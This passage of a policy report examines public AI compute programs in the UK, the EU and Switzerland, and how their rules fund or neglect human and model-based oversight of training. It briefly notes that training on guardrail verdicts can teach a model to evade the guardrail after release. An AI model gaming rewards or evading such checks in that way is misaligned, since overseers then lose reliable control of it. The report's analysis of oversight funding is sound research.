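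Zenith uses AMD's MI355X chips, eight to a server. Each chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a single server could hold a very large open model to act as a judge. The government spent £36 million to increase the Cambridge center's computing power sixfold (insideHPC, *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge*, 2026). The university's guide doesn't list the total number of chips, so Zenith's yearly supply of GPU-hours is hard to estimate. Another public program, the National Compute Resource, helped pay for the machine, so AIRR users presumably get only part of its time.

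In January 2025 the government promised to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030, and it has committed an extra £1 billion to do so. A twentyfold increase on Isambard-AI alone would be about 109,000 H100-equivalents. DSIT planned to combine its own machines with rented cloud capacity, according to its procurement notice *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute*. Most of the expansion is still to come, and in July 2026 DSIT was looking for a site for a further supercomputer (DSIT, 2026).

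The machines are filling up. London Economics, whose evaluation Salmon describes, counted 414 projects at 43 universities. It found that capacity had met demand in the early period but saw signs that it was becoming a constraint as start-ups joined. The start-up offer alone drew more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU-hours in three months, according to TechRadar's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece*. The writer works for a company that sells compute and so has a commercial interest in claims of a shortage, but if the figure is right, start-ups asked for more than Isambard-AI could supply in a year.

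### The access routes

AIRR has no single application process. UKRI and the department keep two small routes open permanently and announce larger calls from time to time.

| Route | Who could apply | Compute per project | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, companies and other organizations | 10,000 GPU-hours over 3 months | Open |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | 20,000 GPU-hours over 3 months | Open |
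| Innovator | Teams from universities, industry and other organizations | 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours over 6 months | Closed in January 2026 |
| AI for Science call | Researchers in set scientific fields | 200,000 or 1 million GPU-hours | Closed in December 2025 |
| AI open access call | Universities, companies and public bodies | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours over 6 or 12 months | Closed in July 2026 |
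| Cloud access call | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to £400,000 in cloud credits | Closed in July 2026 |
| Sovereign AI | A few start-ups | No published limit | First round closed |

Gateway is meant for newcomers and for testing code before a larger application. A staff member gives each proposal a light review for a novel use of AI, clear outputs and support for government priorities. Every two weeks, UKRI sorts the proposals into three tiers. When there aren't enough GPU-hours, it allocates them partly by lottery, giving priority to people who have not used AIRR before. The 10,000 GPU-hours would cover about 40 runs of the DecomposeRL experiment with its large judge.

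Companies can get twice as much compute through Rapid Access as through Gateway. UKRI aims to give successful Rapid Access applicants access within two weeks, compared with about a month for Gateway. Reviewers check only whether the project is in scope, whether AIRR would add value and whether anyone has raised compliance concerns. Two weeks is quick enough to help a small developer in the middle of a project, but NAIRR's ordinary route is too slow for that.

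On the Innovator route, UKRI released the hours in stages. It expected applicants to have used a smaller award first, and it treated the first month as a trial for those who had not. It held back the remaining hours until the team had shown that its plans were feasible and would scale. The trial tested technical readiness, but a funder could use the same arrangement to ask for evidence that a project's graders work before releasing most of its compute.

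Sovereign AI is a government-backed venture fund that invests in start-ups and can also give them time on AIRR. Its *Offer Beyond Investment* lists the fund's focus areas as including compute efficiency, new kinds of models, health, scientific discovery, systems with both civilian and military uses, and trust and assurance. A start-up that builds oversight tools would fit. The fund judges applicants on their strategic relevance to the UK, path to growth, technical quality and need for compute. It carries out due diligence and expects applicants to obey the law, including copyright law, but lists no requirement about how they supervise their models.

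One selection criterion in an earlier pilot call for Isambard-AI users was evidence that applicants were held back "by scale of compute, not expertise" (UK government, 2025). Careful human checking is usually held back more by a shortage of expert reviewers than by a shortage of chips.

### How the largest call chose its projects

In 2026, the largest awards came through the open access call, which had a budget of up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI (UK government, *AI open access call*, 2026). That was about a sixth of what the machine could supply in a year, and enough for five projects of the maximum size or 160 of the minimum.

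UKRI first checked that each proposal was eligible. Applicants then marked one another's work, in a system called distributed peer review. Each received up to five proposals, drawn so that their scores could not affect their own ranking, and anyone who missed the reviewing deadline lost their own application. Reviewers considered four things:

- how well the proposal fitted the priority areas, and how credible its results would be
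- how ambitious and novel it was, or whether it offered an opportunity that would be impossible without AIRR
- whether the team had used GPUs before and needed more compute to make progress
- how the team would handle ethical questions and responsible research

The scores put each application in one of three tiers. Top-tier projects received hours first, by lottery if there weren't enough for all of them, and middle-tier projects could then enter a lottery for any hours left. UKRI and BIST made the final decision. The lottery is a sensible response to the limits of peer review, since five rival applicants can recognize a strong proposal but can't reliably rank the fortieth against the forty-first. It also means that even a good oversight project might not get the hours.

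The fourth criterion lets reviewers give some credit for oversight, which NAIRR's criteria do not. A team planning to train a model could describe how it would check outputs and catch reward hacking. But reviewers would be judging how responsibly the team worked, not whether it had learned anything about supervising AI.

### What the science priority leaves out

The call's priority areas were engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. AI safety and oversight were not among them. AI for scientific discovery is broad enough to include new algorithms and software tools, so a researcher could have proposed a better way to check AI-generated proofs or experimental results. It would have been harder to persuade reviewers to support a project on whether a weak judge can supervise a stronger model in general, particularly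 if the reviewers were applicants from biology and fusion.

Safety research fits more easily into Gateway, the smallest route. UKRI's examples of suitable topics for it include algorithms that resist attack and explain their decisions, and methods that detect bias. A researcher can therefore get 10,000 GPU-hours for work close to oversight, but may have to present that work as science to compete for a million hours. This is awkward for researchers developing oversight methods, which also need testing on large models.

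Safety was one of AIRR's original purposes. BidStats' *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource*, a copy of the contract notice for AIRR's evaluation, lists "safer AI" among the policy objectives, along with more scientific output, a skilled workforce and wider adoption. Salmon's account of the results covers new products, skills and partnerships. About two-fifths of users said access had led to innovations, products or services.

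### Compute without wages

Under the open call's terms, "no funding is provided", and Gateway and Rapid Access provide none either. For much AI research this is only an inconvenience, because a university already employs the people who write the code. Oversight-heavy training also needs people to check outputs, and their work grows with the number of outputs they have to check.

In the hypothetical training run described earlier, model judges and critics used about 300,000 GPU-hours, and people spent 50,000 hours auditing their work, or one hour for every six GPU-hours. If a team spent a whole Gateway award on judges and critics, an audit at the same rate would take nearly 1,700 hours, which is full-time work for three people over the three months of the award. The audit would cost about $100,000, while the computing time would be worth about $20,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. If a team spent the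 largest open-call award the same way, the audit would take about 117 person-years and cost $14 million.

Real projects would spend many of their hours on training the model, so these are upper limits. Still, a research group that wins more compute doesn't automatically gain the staff to supervise its use. The group will probably run a smaller audit, rely more on model judges, or choose problems with known answers, which avoids the hard part of oversight.

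In the cloud pilot, the Hartree Centre, a public computing laboratory, provides research software engineers to projects that need them. The engineers can get a training system running, but their role doesn't include grading its outputs. Sovereign AI runs a separate procurement scheme worth up to £180 million. In one of the scheme's first four challenges, it asks companies for ways to manage the risks of AI agents, including through monitoring. A company that won a contract would have money to pay staff and could also apply for AIRR time.

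Under the terms, UKRI and BIST may also pause a project's access to make room for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements", although they promise as much notice as possible. A pause could interrupt a long training run, and a company with a release date might have to finish the run on rented machines.

### How subsidy rules limit free compute for companies

Free computing time counts as a subsidy when a company receives it, so AIRR awards must comply with the Subsidy Control Act 2022. UKRI applies the law by limiting the share of a project's eligible costs that free compute may cover, and the company must pay the rest. Universities are exempt from this requirement.

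| Size of company | Feasibility studies and industrial research | Experimental development |
|---|---|---|
| Micro or small | 70% | 45% |
| Medium | 60% | 35% |
| Large | 50% | 25% |

The limits are stricter for experimental development because that work is closer to a product that the company can sell. The least that a company must spend follows from the limit:

value of the compute × (100 − limit) ÷ limit

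Suppose a small company receives 200,000 GPU-hours, worth $400,000 at $2 an hour. It must spend at least $171,000 of its own money on the project if the work is industrial research, or $489,000 if it is experimental development. A large company with a Gateway award worth $20,000 would have to put in $60,000 for experimental development, which makes AIRR almost irrelevant to a frontier lab. The open call didn't list a rate for large companies.

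If UKRI accepts auditors' wages as a project cost, paying people to check outputs raises the amount of free compute a company may receive. For a small company doing development work, each extra dollar of wages permits another 82 cents of compute. In the hypothetical run at $1 per million tokens, judge and critic compute made up 17 percent of the oversight bill, well under every limit in the table. At $10 per million tokens it made up 67 percent, and only a small company doing industrial research could receive all of that compute free. Compute for training the model itself would raise the share further.

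However, the rules treat all eligible costs alike. A company can meet its share with engineers' salaries or software development, which UKRI specifically welcomes, and hire no auditors. Companies must spend money alongside the grant, but none of it has to go toward supervision.

BIST handled the cloud pilot under a simplified subsidy procedure. It planned to give about 20 companies up to £400,000 in credits each, according to the UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026). At $2 an hour, £400,000 would buy around 270,000 GPU-hours, most of what the judges and critics needed in the hypothetical run. Large cloud providers often charge more. Assessors scored "additionality", meaning the difference public support would make. If too many companies applied, BIST would filter the applications and then choose by ballot.

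A ballot would be valuable for research because the winners and losers would differ only by chance. BIST expects both groups to take part in surveys and interviews. The department could, at very little extra cost, ask each company what it spent on checking its models and find out whether free compute increases that spending.

### The AI Security Institute and the Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the government body that tests advanced AI models and studies how to control them. It does not appear to publish how much compute it uses. When the government launched it in 2023, as the AI Safety Institute, ministers promised it priority access to AIRR, but the terms of the public routes list no hours reserved for it. The power to pause other users' work for urgent national needs could free compute for AISI in an emergency. Much of its testing presumably runs on the developers'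 own machines, because the companies that own the most capable models don't hand over the weights.

AISI supports outside researchers through the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems follow human intentions and remain under human control. It is the clearest British example of support that can cover both parts of the cost of oversight. According to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, projects typically receive £50,000 to £1 million and computing time from Amazon Web Services (AWS). When the UK government announced the fund in July 2025, it said AWS would contribute up to £5 million in cloud credits. Private investors may also back commercial work.

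The fund started with just over £15 million. When the AI Security Institute announced the first 60 grants, it said the total had reached £27 million. OpenAI gave $7.5 million, about a fifth of that total, and explained that alignment research requiring frontier models and a lot of compute is "often difficult for independent researchers to explore". Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes, UKRI and several philanthropic funders. AI companies are thus helping to fund independent research into supervising products like their own, through a program led by a government institute.

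These sums are large for the field, though small by other standards. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Safeguarded AI, a program of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has a budget of £59 million.

In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the AI Security Institute says that many of the alignment questions in the fund's research agenda concern scalable oversight and debate because its teams have worked on these areas, not because it considers other areas less important. The institute also asks for benchmarks that measure oversight on tasks where human evaluation is limited. Such benchmarks need tasks whose answers the researchers know but the overseer can't easily find, so that the researchers can count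 how often the overseer is right.

Split evenly among the first 60 projects, £27 million would come to £450,000 each (about $600,000), or less if the fund has kept money for later rounds. Suppose a team used its grant to test whether people can judge debates on questions without clear-cut answers, which the Google DeepMind experiment left open. At $60 an hour, the grant would pay for 10,000 hours of judging, or 20,000 debates at half an hour each, with nothing left for the researchers' salaries. An equal share of the AWS credits, about $110,000, would generate nearly 1.9 million debates at the price Elasky and colleagues paid, far more than the team could pay people to judge.

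Training needs far more computing time than generating debates, and AWS credits on this scale would cover little of it. At $2 an hour, $110,000 buys 55,000 GPU-hours, which barely reaches the minimum award in AIRR's open call. The natural solution would be for a university team to pay its staff from an Alignment Project grant and run its experiments on Isambard-AI, but the team would have to win two competitions with different priorities, and the larger AIRR calls have so far favored science.

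On October 14, 2026, NVIDIA pledged compute worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, which is far more computing time than the Alignment Project has offered. Most of it will go to the wider research community, and the rest to Imperial College London and to two new laboratories led by Oxford and University College London. British cloud companies will supply the machines. At $2 per GPU-hour, $50 million a year would buy 25 million GPU-hours, three times the budget of the open call, although NVIDIA may value its donation at a higher hourly price, which would mean fewer hours.

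This compute is reserved for safety research, unlike the time on Isambard-AI. It comes from Nvidia, whose sales depend on demand for AI chips, and the pledge covers only five years. Nvidia described the pledge as a donation of compute, so researchers who need people to check their results will have to find money for wages elsewhere.

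## The EU's AI Factories and AI Gigafactories

The European Union has two public compute schemes, AI Factories and AI Gigafactories. AI Factories are supercomputing centers where researchers and companies can apply for free computing time on government-funded machines. AI Gigafactories would be much larger sites that private consortia build and run, with public authorities promising to buy some of the computing time. Some Factories are already operating, while the Gigafactories exist only as a call for bids. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a partnership of the EU, participating countries and private members, is responsible for both schemes.

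### What the AI Factories offer

The network will have 19 Factories, some running and others still under construction, according to DN's *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*, which takes the figure from Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology. Its machines include LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and MareNostrum 5 in Spain. The most powerful is JUPITER in Germany, with about 24,000 H100-equivalents according to EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), the main document of the Gigafactory call. If AI users had the whole machine around the clock, it would supply about 210 million GPU-hours a year, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI, but they share it with climate scientists, physicists and others. A second machine of similar rank, Alice Recoque, should arrive in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers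 confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

When EuroHPC JU opened the Factories to industry in 2025, it offered three access modes.

| Access mode | Intended users | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | Newcomers to supercomputing | Up to 5,000 |
| Fast Lane | Teams that already know how to use such machines | Up to 50,000 |
| Large Scale | Teams with bigger training projects | More than 50,000 |

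Start-ups, small and medium-sized companies, and academic researchers get free computing time for research and innovation. As in the UK, they get no money for wages.

A full Fast Lane award would cover a sixth of the judge and critic time in the hypothetical training run. This is an overestimate, because LUMI and Leonardo use chips older than the H100.

The policy think tank interface found that the Factories suit medium-sized models, and the award sizes are consistent with this. At the H100's peak speed, 50,000 GPU-hours is roughly 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1 percent of what GPT-4 took. A Large Scale award can go well beyond that, but no single user is likely to get a machine like JUPITER to itself for long. This limit matters less for oversight research than for a company trying to rival the leading models. Most of the published experiments on judges and critics used small or medium-sized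 models, and a university group could repeat many of them on a Factory machine, though it couldn't test whether the results hold for a much stronger model.

### A prize for training large models

The Commission has also awarded compute through a competition, the Large AI Grand Challenge. In 2024 it chose four companies, Lingua Custodia, Multiverse Computing, Tilde and Unbabel, to share €1 million in prize money and 8 million GPU-hours on LUMI and Leonardo. Each was to train a language model with at least 30 billion parameters from scratch. The Commission expected them to release their models for non-commercial use or publish their findings.

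This is one of the few public awards of large-scale compute that came with cash. Split equally, the money came to €250,000 per winner, which would pay for fewer than 5,000 hours of auditing at $60 an hour, a tenth of what the hypothetical training run needed. The winners presumably had more pressing uses for it, such as engineers' salaries. The task also steered them toward pretraining, when nobody grades the model's outputs. They would have had more reason to spend on supervision if the competition had set a reliability target for the finished model as well as a minimum size.

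### How the Gigafactory money works

The EU created the legal basis for Gigafactories in January 2026, when it amended the regulation that governs EuroHPC JU. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the amendment, Regulation 2026/150, allowed public authorities either to contribute directly to the cost of the computing equipment or to make an equivalent contribution by guaranteeing to buy computing time. EuroHPC JU's July 2026 call for bids uses the second option. Such guarantees are called off-take contracts. They are common in the energy industry, where a buyer's promise helps the builder of a power plant to borrow.

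A winning consortium has up to 18 months after signing to get the first chips running. Public payments begin only once those chips are running, and continue for five years at prices agreed in advance. The consortium pays for construction, electricity and staff, and sells other customers the capacity that public authorities don't buy. EuroHPC JU estimates that each site will need at least €4 billion to €5 billion of investment and describes the public authorities as a "strategic anchor customer", meaning a large early buyer whose commitment reassures investors.

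The call is for four medium-sized sites and three large ones, each built in two phases. The table gives the minimum size of a site in H100-equivalents and totals the public funding, assuming that member states match the EU's contribution exactly.

| | Four medium sites | Three large sites | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: minimum chips per site | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 in total |
| Phase 1: EU money | €0.4 billion | €0.6 billion | €1 billion |
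| Phase 1: EU and national money | €0.8 billion | €1.2 billion | €2 billion |
| Phase 2: minimum chips per site | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 in total |
| Phase 2: additional EU money | Up to €1.6 billion | Up to €2.4 billion | Up to €4 billion |
| Phase 2: additional EU and national money | Up to €3.2 billion | Up to €4.8 billion | Up to €8 billion |

The headline figure of €10 billion is therefore correct, but only the €2 billion for Phase 1 is firm. The EU's €4 billion for Phase 2 depends on its budget for 2028 to 2034, which EU institutions have not yet agreed on.

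In both phases, the EU may also contribute no more than 17 percent of what the consortium invests in computing equipment. To receive the full €200 million in Phase 1, a large site must therefore invest at least €1.18 billion in equipment, or about €29,000 per H100-equivalent if it builds the minimum of 40,000. A consortium that pays less for its chips receives less EU money. To receive the full €1 billion over both phases, it must invest about €5.9 billion. Member states must at least match the EU's contribution, which brings the public total to about 34 percent of the equipment cost. Public money covers a smaller share of the site's total cost, because buildings, power supply and years of running costs don't count toward the limit.

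Phase 1 would still buy a lot of computing time. At €2 per H100-hour, the €400 million a year would buy 200 million hours. That is about a tenth of what 220,000 H100s could supply in a year and four times the yearly capacity of Isambard-AI. The authorities will get fewer hours than this because they are buying managed services, which cost more than bare chip time. Even so, 1 percent of those hours would cover the judges and critics for six hypothetical training runs a year.

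The specifications also help with large training runs, which need thousands of chips at once. When the authorities ask, the operator must make its best efforts to provide the computing time as one undivided block with priority over other work. This is not a guarantee, and a commercial customer with its own contract may be hard to displace.

### The moving deadline

Bids for all seven sites were due on November 12, 2026, but in October EuroHPC JU postponed the deadline to December 3. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the delay came after EuroHPC JU had received no bids. The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because a consortium preparing an offer worth billions of euros has little reason to submit it three weeks early.

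On November 5 the deadline for medium sites moved again, to February 4, 2027, so that governments could finish their budgets and submit financial commitments. The notice, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), also required bidders to resubmit any drafts and tenders already in the system. On November 25 the deadline for large sites moved to December 30, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026). In late November both competitions were still open, and there was no official count of bids for either.

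The delay is partly due to national budgets. A government has to commit money before a site on its territory can win. EuroHPC JU let governments that had not yet adopted their 2026 budgets make a provisional commitment, which they had to confirm six weeks before the bidding deadline. In ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026), Virkkunen called the delay "very regrettable" but said member states had asked for it to arrange financing and contracts.

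Some companies also doubt that the sites will find customers. Early interest was strong, and EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Consultations* counts 76 proposals for 60 sites in 2025. But Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports growing skepticism among participants interviewed by another outlet. Their main worry was that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. They put current demand at about 30 percent training and 70 percent use of finished models. This account is second-hand, and the participants have an interest in better terms. But if few customers train models at a Gigafactory, few will need computing time to supervise training there, however much is available.

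The interviewees also objected to a 50/50 split between training and use. The 50/50 split in the specifications is between two levels of service, and it applies only to the time that public authorities buy at the medium sites. An operator can sell the rest of its capacity for any kind of work.

Several consortia are still preparing bids. According to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*, Spain's consortium includes the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, Telefónica and Multiverse Computing, a Grand Challenge winner. Portugal has guaranteed its candidate site a grid connection and been negotiating a joint bid with Spain. Virkkunen hopes projects can start within a year. If consortia sign contracts in late 2027 and use the full 18 months, the first public hours will become available in the first half of 2029.

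### The conditions in the tender

The specifications require each Gigafactory project to comply with the EU's AI Act. This adds little for model developers, because the Act already applies to anyone who puts a model on the European market. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained them. If training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and its developer must also evaluate it, test it against attack, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A customer using all 40,000 chips of a large Phase 1 site would cross that threshold in about four days at peak speed, or twelve at a third of peak speed. But these extra duties don't specify how a developer should grade outputs during training or how many outputs people should check.

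The user screening requirements go further than the ordinary law. The operator must screen requests for access to any part of the site, including capacity that a large cloud company rents and resells to its own customers. If an access agreement with an organization from outside the EU might raise concerns about Europe's security, strategic assets or autonomy, a Public Governance Body must approve it first. The screening checks who the users are and whether they threaten European interests, so an operator could approve a developer whose grader is easily fooled without breaking the rules.

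Substantial changes to a site's ownership, finances, legal structure or purpose also require the Public Governance Body's approval. The body regularly monitors what types of users a site serves and how the operator screens them, and it may suggest further measures to ensure that users meet the access conditions. This gives public officials ongoing information about who uses the chips, which neither NAIRR nor AIRR has at commercial sites. The specifications give the body no role in reviewing training methods.

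The sovereignty rules are the most detailed. They include the following requirements:

- EU entities or citizens must control the company that coordinates each project.
- Operational data, including logs and metadata, must stay in the EU and under the law of a member state.
- Qualified staff in the EU must run the critical systems.
- The bidder should plan for a European-controlled software stack within four years of opening.

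Large commercial customers may keep control over the capacity they rent, and the services they sell from it are exempt from the sovereignty and data-residency conditions. The call allows global cloud companies to be anchor customers too, since European demand may not fill the sites at first. Open Future sees a contradiction here, since the customers most able to make the sites viable are likely to include the companies whose dominance the policy is supposed to reduce. The exemption doesn't cover user screening, and companies must still comply with the AI Act.

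With the exemption, EuroHPC JU gave up control over data for part of each site to attract large customers, even though sovereignty is one of the program's main purposes. It would have an even harder time making these customers follow rules on how they supervise training, but it could still set such rules for the share of computing time that the public buys.

### What earns a bidder points

EuroHPC JU will evaluate each bid in two parts. In the first, technical quality and financial feasibility each count for 40 percent of the score, and potential impact counts for 20 percent. The second part combines that score with the site's scale, its service level and the price of its computing time.

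| Technical criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Location, power supply, computing and networking equipment | 24 |
| Quality of service, including security and trustworthiness | 15 |
| Speed on standard training and inference tests | 15 |
| The consortium's experience and governance | 12 |
| Sustainability and energy efficiency | 10 |
| Objectives and technical quality | 8 |
| Work plan | 8 |
| Security of the supply chain | 8 |

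None of the technical or impact criteria awards points for how customers supervise the models they train. The closest criterion mentions trustworthiness and is worth 6 percent of the first-part score. Its detailed guidance covers user support, European control of operations, cybersecurity, compliance with EU law and the screening of users. This guidance concerns whether customers can trust the site with their data and doesn't address the trustworthiness of the models they train there.

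This is partly because the call chooses companies to build and run data centers, and a data center operator doesn't design its customers' training runs. Still, EuroHPC JU uses the criteria to pursue public goals that cost bidders money. Energy efficiency is worth 4 percent of the first-part score, and the impact criterion on European added value and autonomy is worth 12 percent. EuroHPC JU could also have awarded points for supporting supervision, for example with a ready-made system that runs judge models alongside training or with secure records of what graders rewarded.

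The price score works against human checking in particular. Bidders quote an hourly price for each type of chip, and a lower price, adjusted for the chip's performance, improves their result. An operator that included a team of experts to review customers' training outputs would have to recover their wages through the hourly price, so it would look more expensive than a rival that offered only software. It might win back a few points under the service criterion, which credits good professional support, but that criterion is only 6 percent of one part of the evaluation, too little to offset a large wage bill. The specifications also aim to keep the price per unit of performance level or falling in Phase 2. Including expert reviewers would make that harder, because their work doesn't get cheaper over time as chip performance usually does.

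### What the purchased services include

Public authorities will buy services at three levels, depending on how much the operator does for the user. At the lowest level, expert teams get chips, storage and scheduling software, and install the rest themselves. The middle level adds prepared tools for training and adapting models, including systems for tracking experiments and registering model versions. At the highest level, users get ready-to-use models and services labelled "trust" in the specifications.

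In Phase 1, 60 percent of the public time at large sites will go to the lower two levels and 40 percent to the highest, while at medium sites the split will be 50/50. If an hour at the highest level costs at least as much as an hour at the other two, the authorities will spend at least €880 million of the €2 billion on the highest level. The trust services are only part of what that money buys, and the call sets no minimum for them.

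The tools at this level are guardrails for safety and compliance, and auditing tools that help users follow rules such as the AI Act. A guardrail is usually a program or a small model that checks what people type into a finished model and what the model answers, and blocks anything that breaks a rule. The intended users are public administrations and smaller companies without AI expertise. A town council, for example, could use a guardrail to stop its chatbot for residents from giving out personal data, but it probably wouldn't train a model at all.

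A developer could use a guardrail's verdicts as part of the reward during training. This would add little computing time, but it would encourage reward hacking, and a model that learned to get past the guardrail in training could also get past it after release.

Auditing tools come closer to supervision, since the AI Act requires developers to document training and the largest ones to evaluate their models. A tool could collect training records, run standard tests and produce the paperwork. But the call doesn't make clear whether the tools would examine the training process or only the finished model. The specifications also don't mention paying for the staff time needed to read the results.

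The ready-to-use models may be more useful for oversight than the trust services. A team could train its model with the middle-level tools and use a stronger hosted model as the judge or critic. Grading is inference, which means running a finished model, and the sites must be able to handle both training and inference on a large scale. One purchase would then cover the training run and the model-based part of its supervision. NAIRR also offers tokens alongside GPU-hours, but from separate donors. This arrangement would work only if the authorities let one project use both kinds of service and the hosted model's license allowed its use in training another model.

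### What State aid law allows governments to demand

EU State aid law generally forbids member states from favoring particular companies with public money in ways that distort competition, unless an exemption applies or the Commission approves. It affects the Gigafactories both when governments pay an operator and when they pass the computing time on to users.

When a government buys something it needs at the market price, the seller gets no special advantage, so the purchase is not state aid. This makes off-take contracts attractive, but it also limits how they can require oversight. The authorities can order a service that includes checking and pay what such a service costs. If they paid well above the market price and described the difference as support for safety, the extra money could count as aid. The clearest way to require more supervision is therefore to define it as part of the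 service, so that every bidder has to offer it and competition sets the price.

The specifications address State aid directly in one case, when national contributions would exceed the EU's. The governments involved then normally reduce their contributions to match. A government can still spend more to get more computing time, but the excess must comply with State aid rules. This provision would apply to a member state that wanted to add its own money for oversight at a Gigafactory. The state could avoid it by using part of its matched share, or by paying for the oversight through a separate program that supports the users.

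Whether a company's free computing time counts as State aid depends on where the money comes from. Funds that an EU body manages without control by member states fall outside State aid law. Hours that EuroHPC JU buys with EU money and gives to a start-up are therefore generally not aid, while the same hours from a national government generally are. The easiest exemption for a government covers small amounts, up to €300,000 per company over three years. At €2 per GPU-hour, that buys 150,000 hours, half of the judge and critic time in the hypothetical run.

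For larger amounts, governments usually rely on the EU's general exemption for research aid. Its basic limits are the same as those in UKRI's table because the UK's system grew out of EU law. Employees' wages count as a cost under the exemption. If a member state gave a small company 300,000 compute hours worth €600,000 for industrial research, the company would have to spend at least €257,000 of its own money. The law doesn't require the company to spend any of that on checking outputs, but it allows the government to require this.

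Under the exemption, a government may not make research aid depend on the use of domestic goods or services, or stop the recipient from exploiting its results in other member states. For example, France could require a company to hire independent auditors for a training run, but it couldn't require them to be French.

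## Whole models trained on publicly funded machines: Switzerland, South Korea and India

Switzerland, South Korea and India have used public money to provide the chips for training large language models from start to finish. Most of the grants described so far cover only part of a project, and the team has to find the rest elsewhere. A complete run includes pretraining and the supervised stages after it, so it gives evidence of how much compute a team uses for checking when a government provides the machines. The Swiss run is by far the best documented, because its developers published their data, code and methods along with the models.

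### Apertus and the Alps supercomputer

Apertus is a family of open language models from ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal technical universities, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The first version came out in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they trained each model on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages.

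CSCS gave the project time on Alps, a supercomputer with 10,752 GH200 chips, about twice as many of these chips as Isambard-AI has. The larger model trained on 2,048 to 4,096 chips at once. Its main run took about 6 million GPU-hours, more than four times the largest award in the UK's open access call. At $2 an hour, that is worth $12 million. Hernández-Cano and colleagues call the 6 million figure an underestimate because it leaves out crashes, downtime and slow running early on. They think a team with a working system could do the run in about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, including overheads.

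The Apertus team put the computation at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about twice what CSET estimated for all of NAIRR's projects by mid-2024, and two thirds of the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The team therefore didn't face the Act's extra duties, and much of its safety work was voluntary.

The grant included help from engineers as well as chips. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how CSCS staff worked around a fault that kept crashing machines, moved the training data to faster storage and wrote custom code for one of the model's components. They also reassigned chips from other parts of Alps when a release deadline was close. A team that received only GPU-hours would have had to hire people to do much of this work.

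### How the team supervised post-training

Post-training had two stages. In the first, the team tried eight data mixtures, then fine-tuned the models on about 4 million examples of good answers, nearly all from existing open datasets. In the second, called preference alignment, several models answered each prompt, a grader scored the answers, and training made the team's models more likely to give answers like the higher-scoring ones.

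The second stage uses Quantile Reward Policy Optimization, an algorithm that trains on answers models have written and graders have scored in advance. It compares each answer with ten reference answers from Apertus itself, and the reward is the fraction of the ten that the answer matches or beats. Hernández-Cano and colleagues chose this method partly because ordinary reinforcement learning, which generates and grades fresh answers throughout training, takes much more computation.

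The team also treated contested topics separately. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, sorted the prompts into 380,537 standard ones and 72,698 controversial ones, where a good answer depends on a person's values. To choose and test the sorter, the team collected 800 labels from volunteers at the two universities. The final version matched the human labels 73 percent of the time, though the volunteers themselves agreed unanimously on only 52 percent of the items.

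For standard prompts, the grader was an 8-billion-parameter reward model that another group had trained on 26 million comparisons between answers. For controversial prompts, the team wrote the Swiss AI Charter, a list of 11 principles that draws on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building. Article 10, for example, requires that people keep ultimate control and that the AI show no sign of self-preservation or power-seeking.

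The team asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each principle. Among those who took a side, an average of 97 percent agreed. But few people would object to "preventing harm" in the abstract, so the survey gives little support to any particular ruling under the charter.

Qwen3-32B, acting as the judge, then read the whole charter, a question and an answer, and scored the answer from 1 to 9. It was told not to think or explain. The team averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it, and then had the judge compare the five best answers to each question in pairs.

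To test the judge, the team had Qwen3-32B make a good answer worse step by step and checked whether the judge ranked the versions correctly. This measures whether the judge detects deliberate damage. Deciding which of two decent answers about immigration better respects the charter is probably harder, and the test includes no human rulings on such pairs for comparison. Some of the judge's success may also come from recognizing its own style of bad writing.

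### The share of compute that went to supervision

Hernández-Cano and colleagues give computing totals for pretraining but none for post-training, so post-training's share is an estimate. As a rule of thumb, processing one token takes about two floating-point operations per model parameter. Each standard prompt had 21 answers: two from each of five outside models, one from a model given a persona based on the charter, and ten from Apertus. The table assumes 20 answers for each controversial prompt.

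| Step | Items | Tokens per item (assumed) | Parameters | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring standard answers | 8.0 million | 1,000 | 8 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |
| Scoring controversial answers against the charter | 1.45 million | 2,500 | 32 billion | 2.3 × 10²⁰ |
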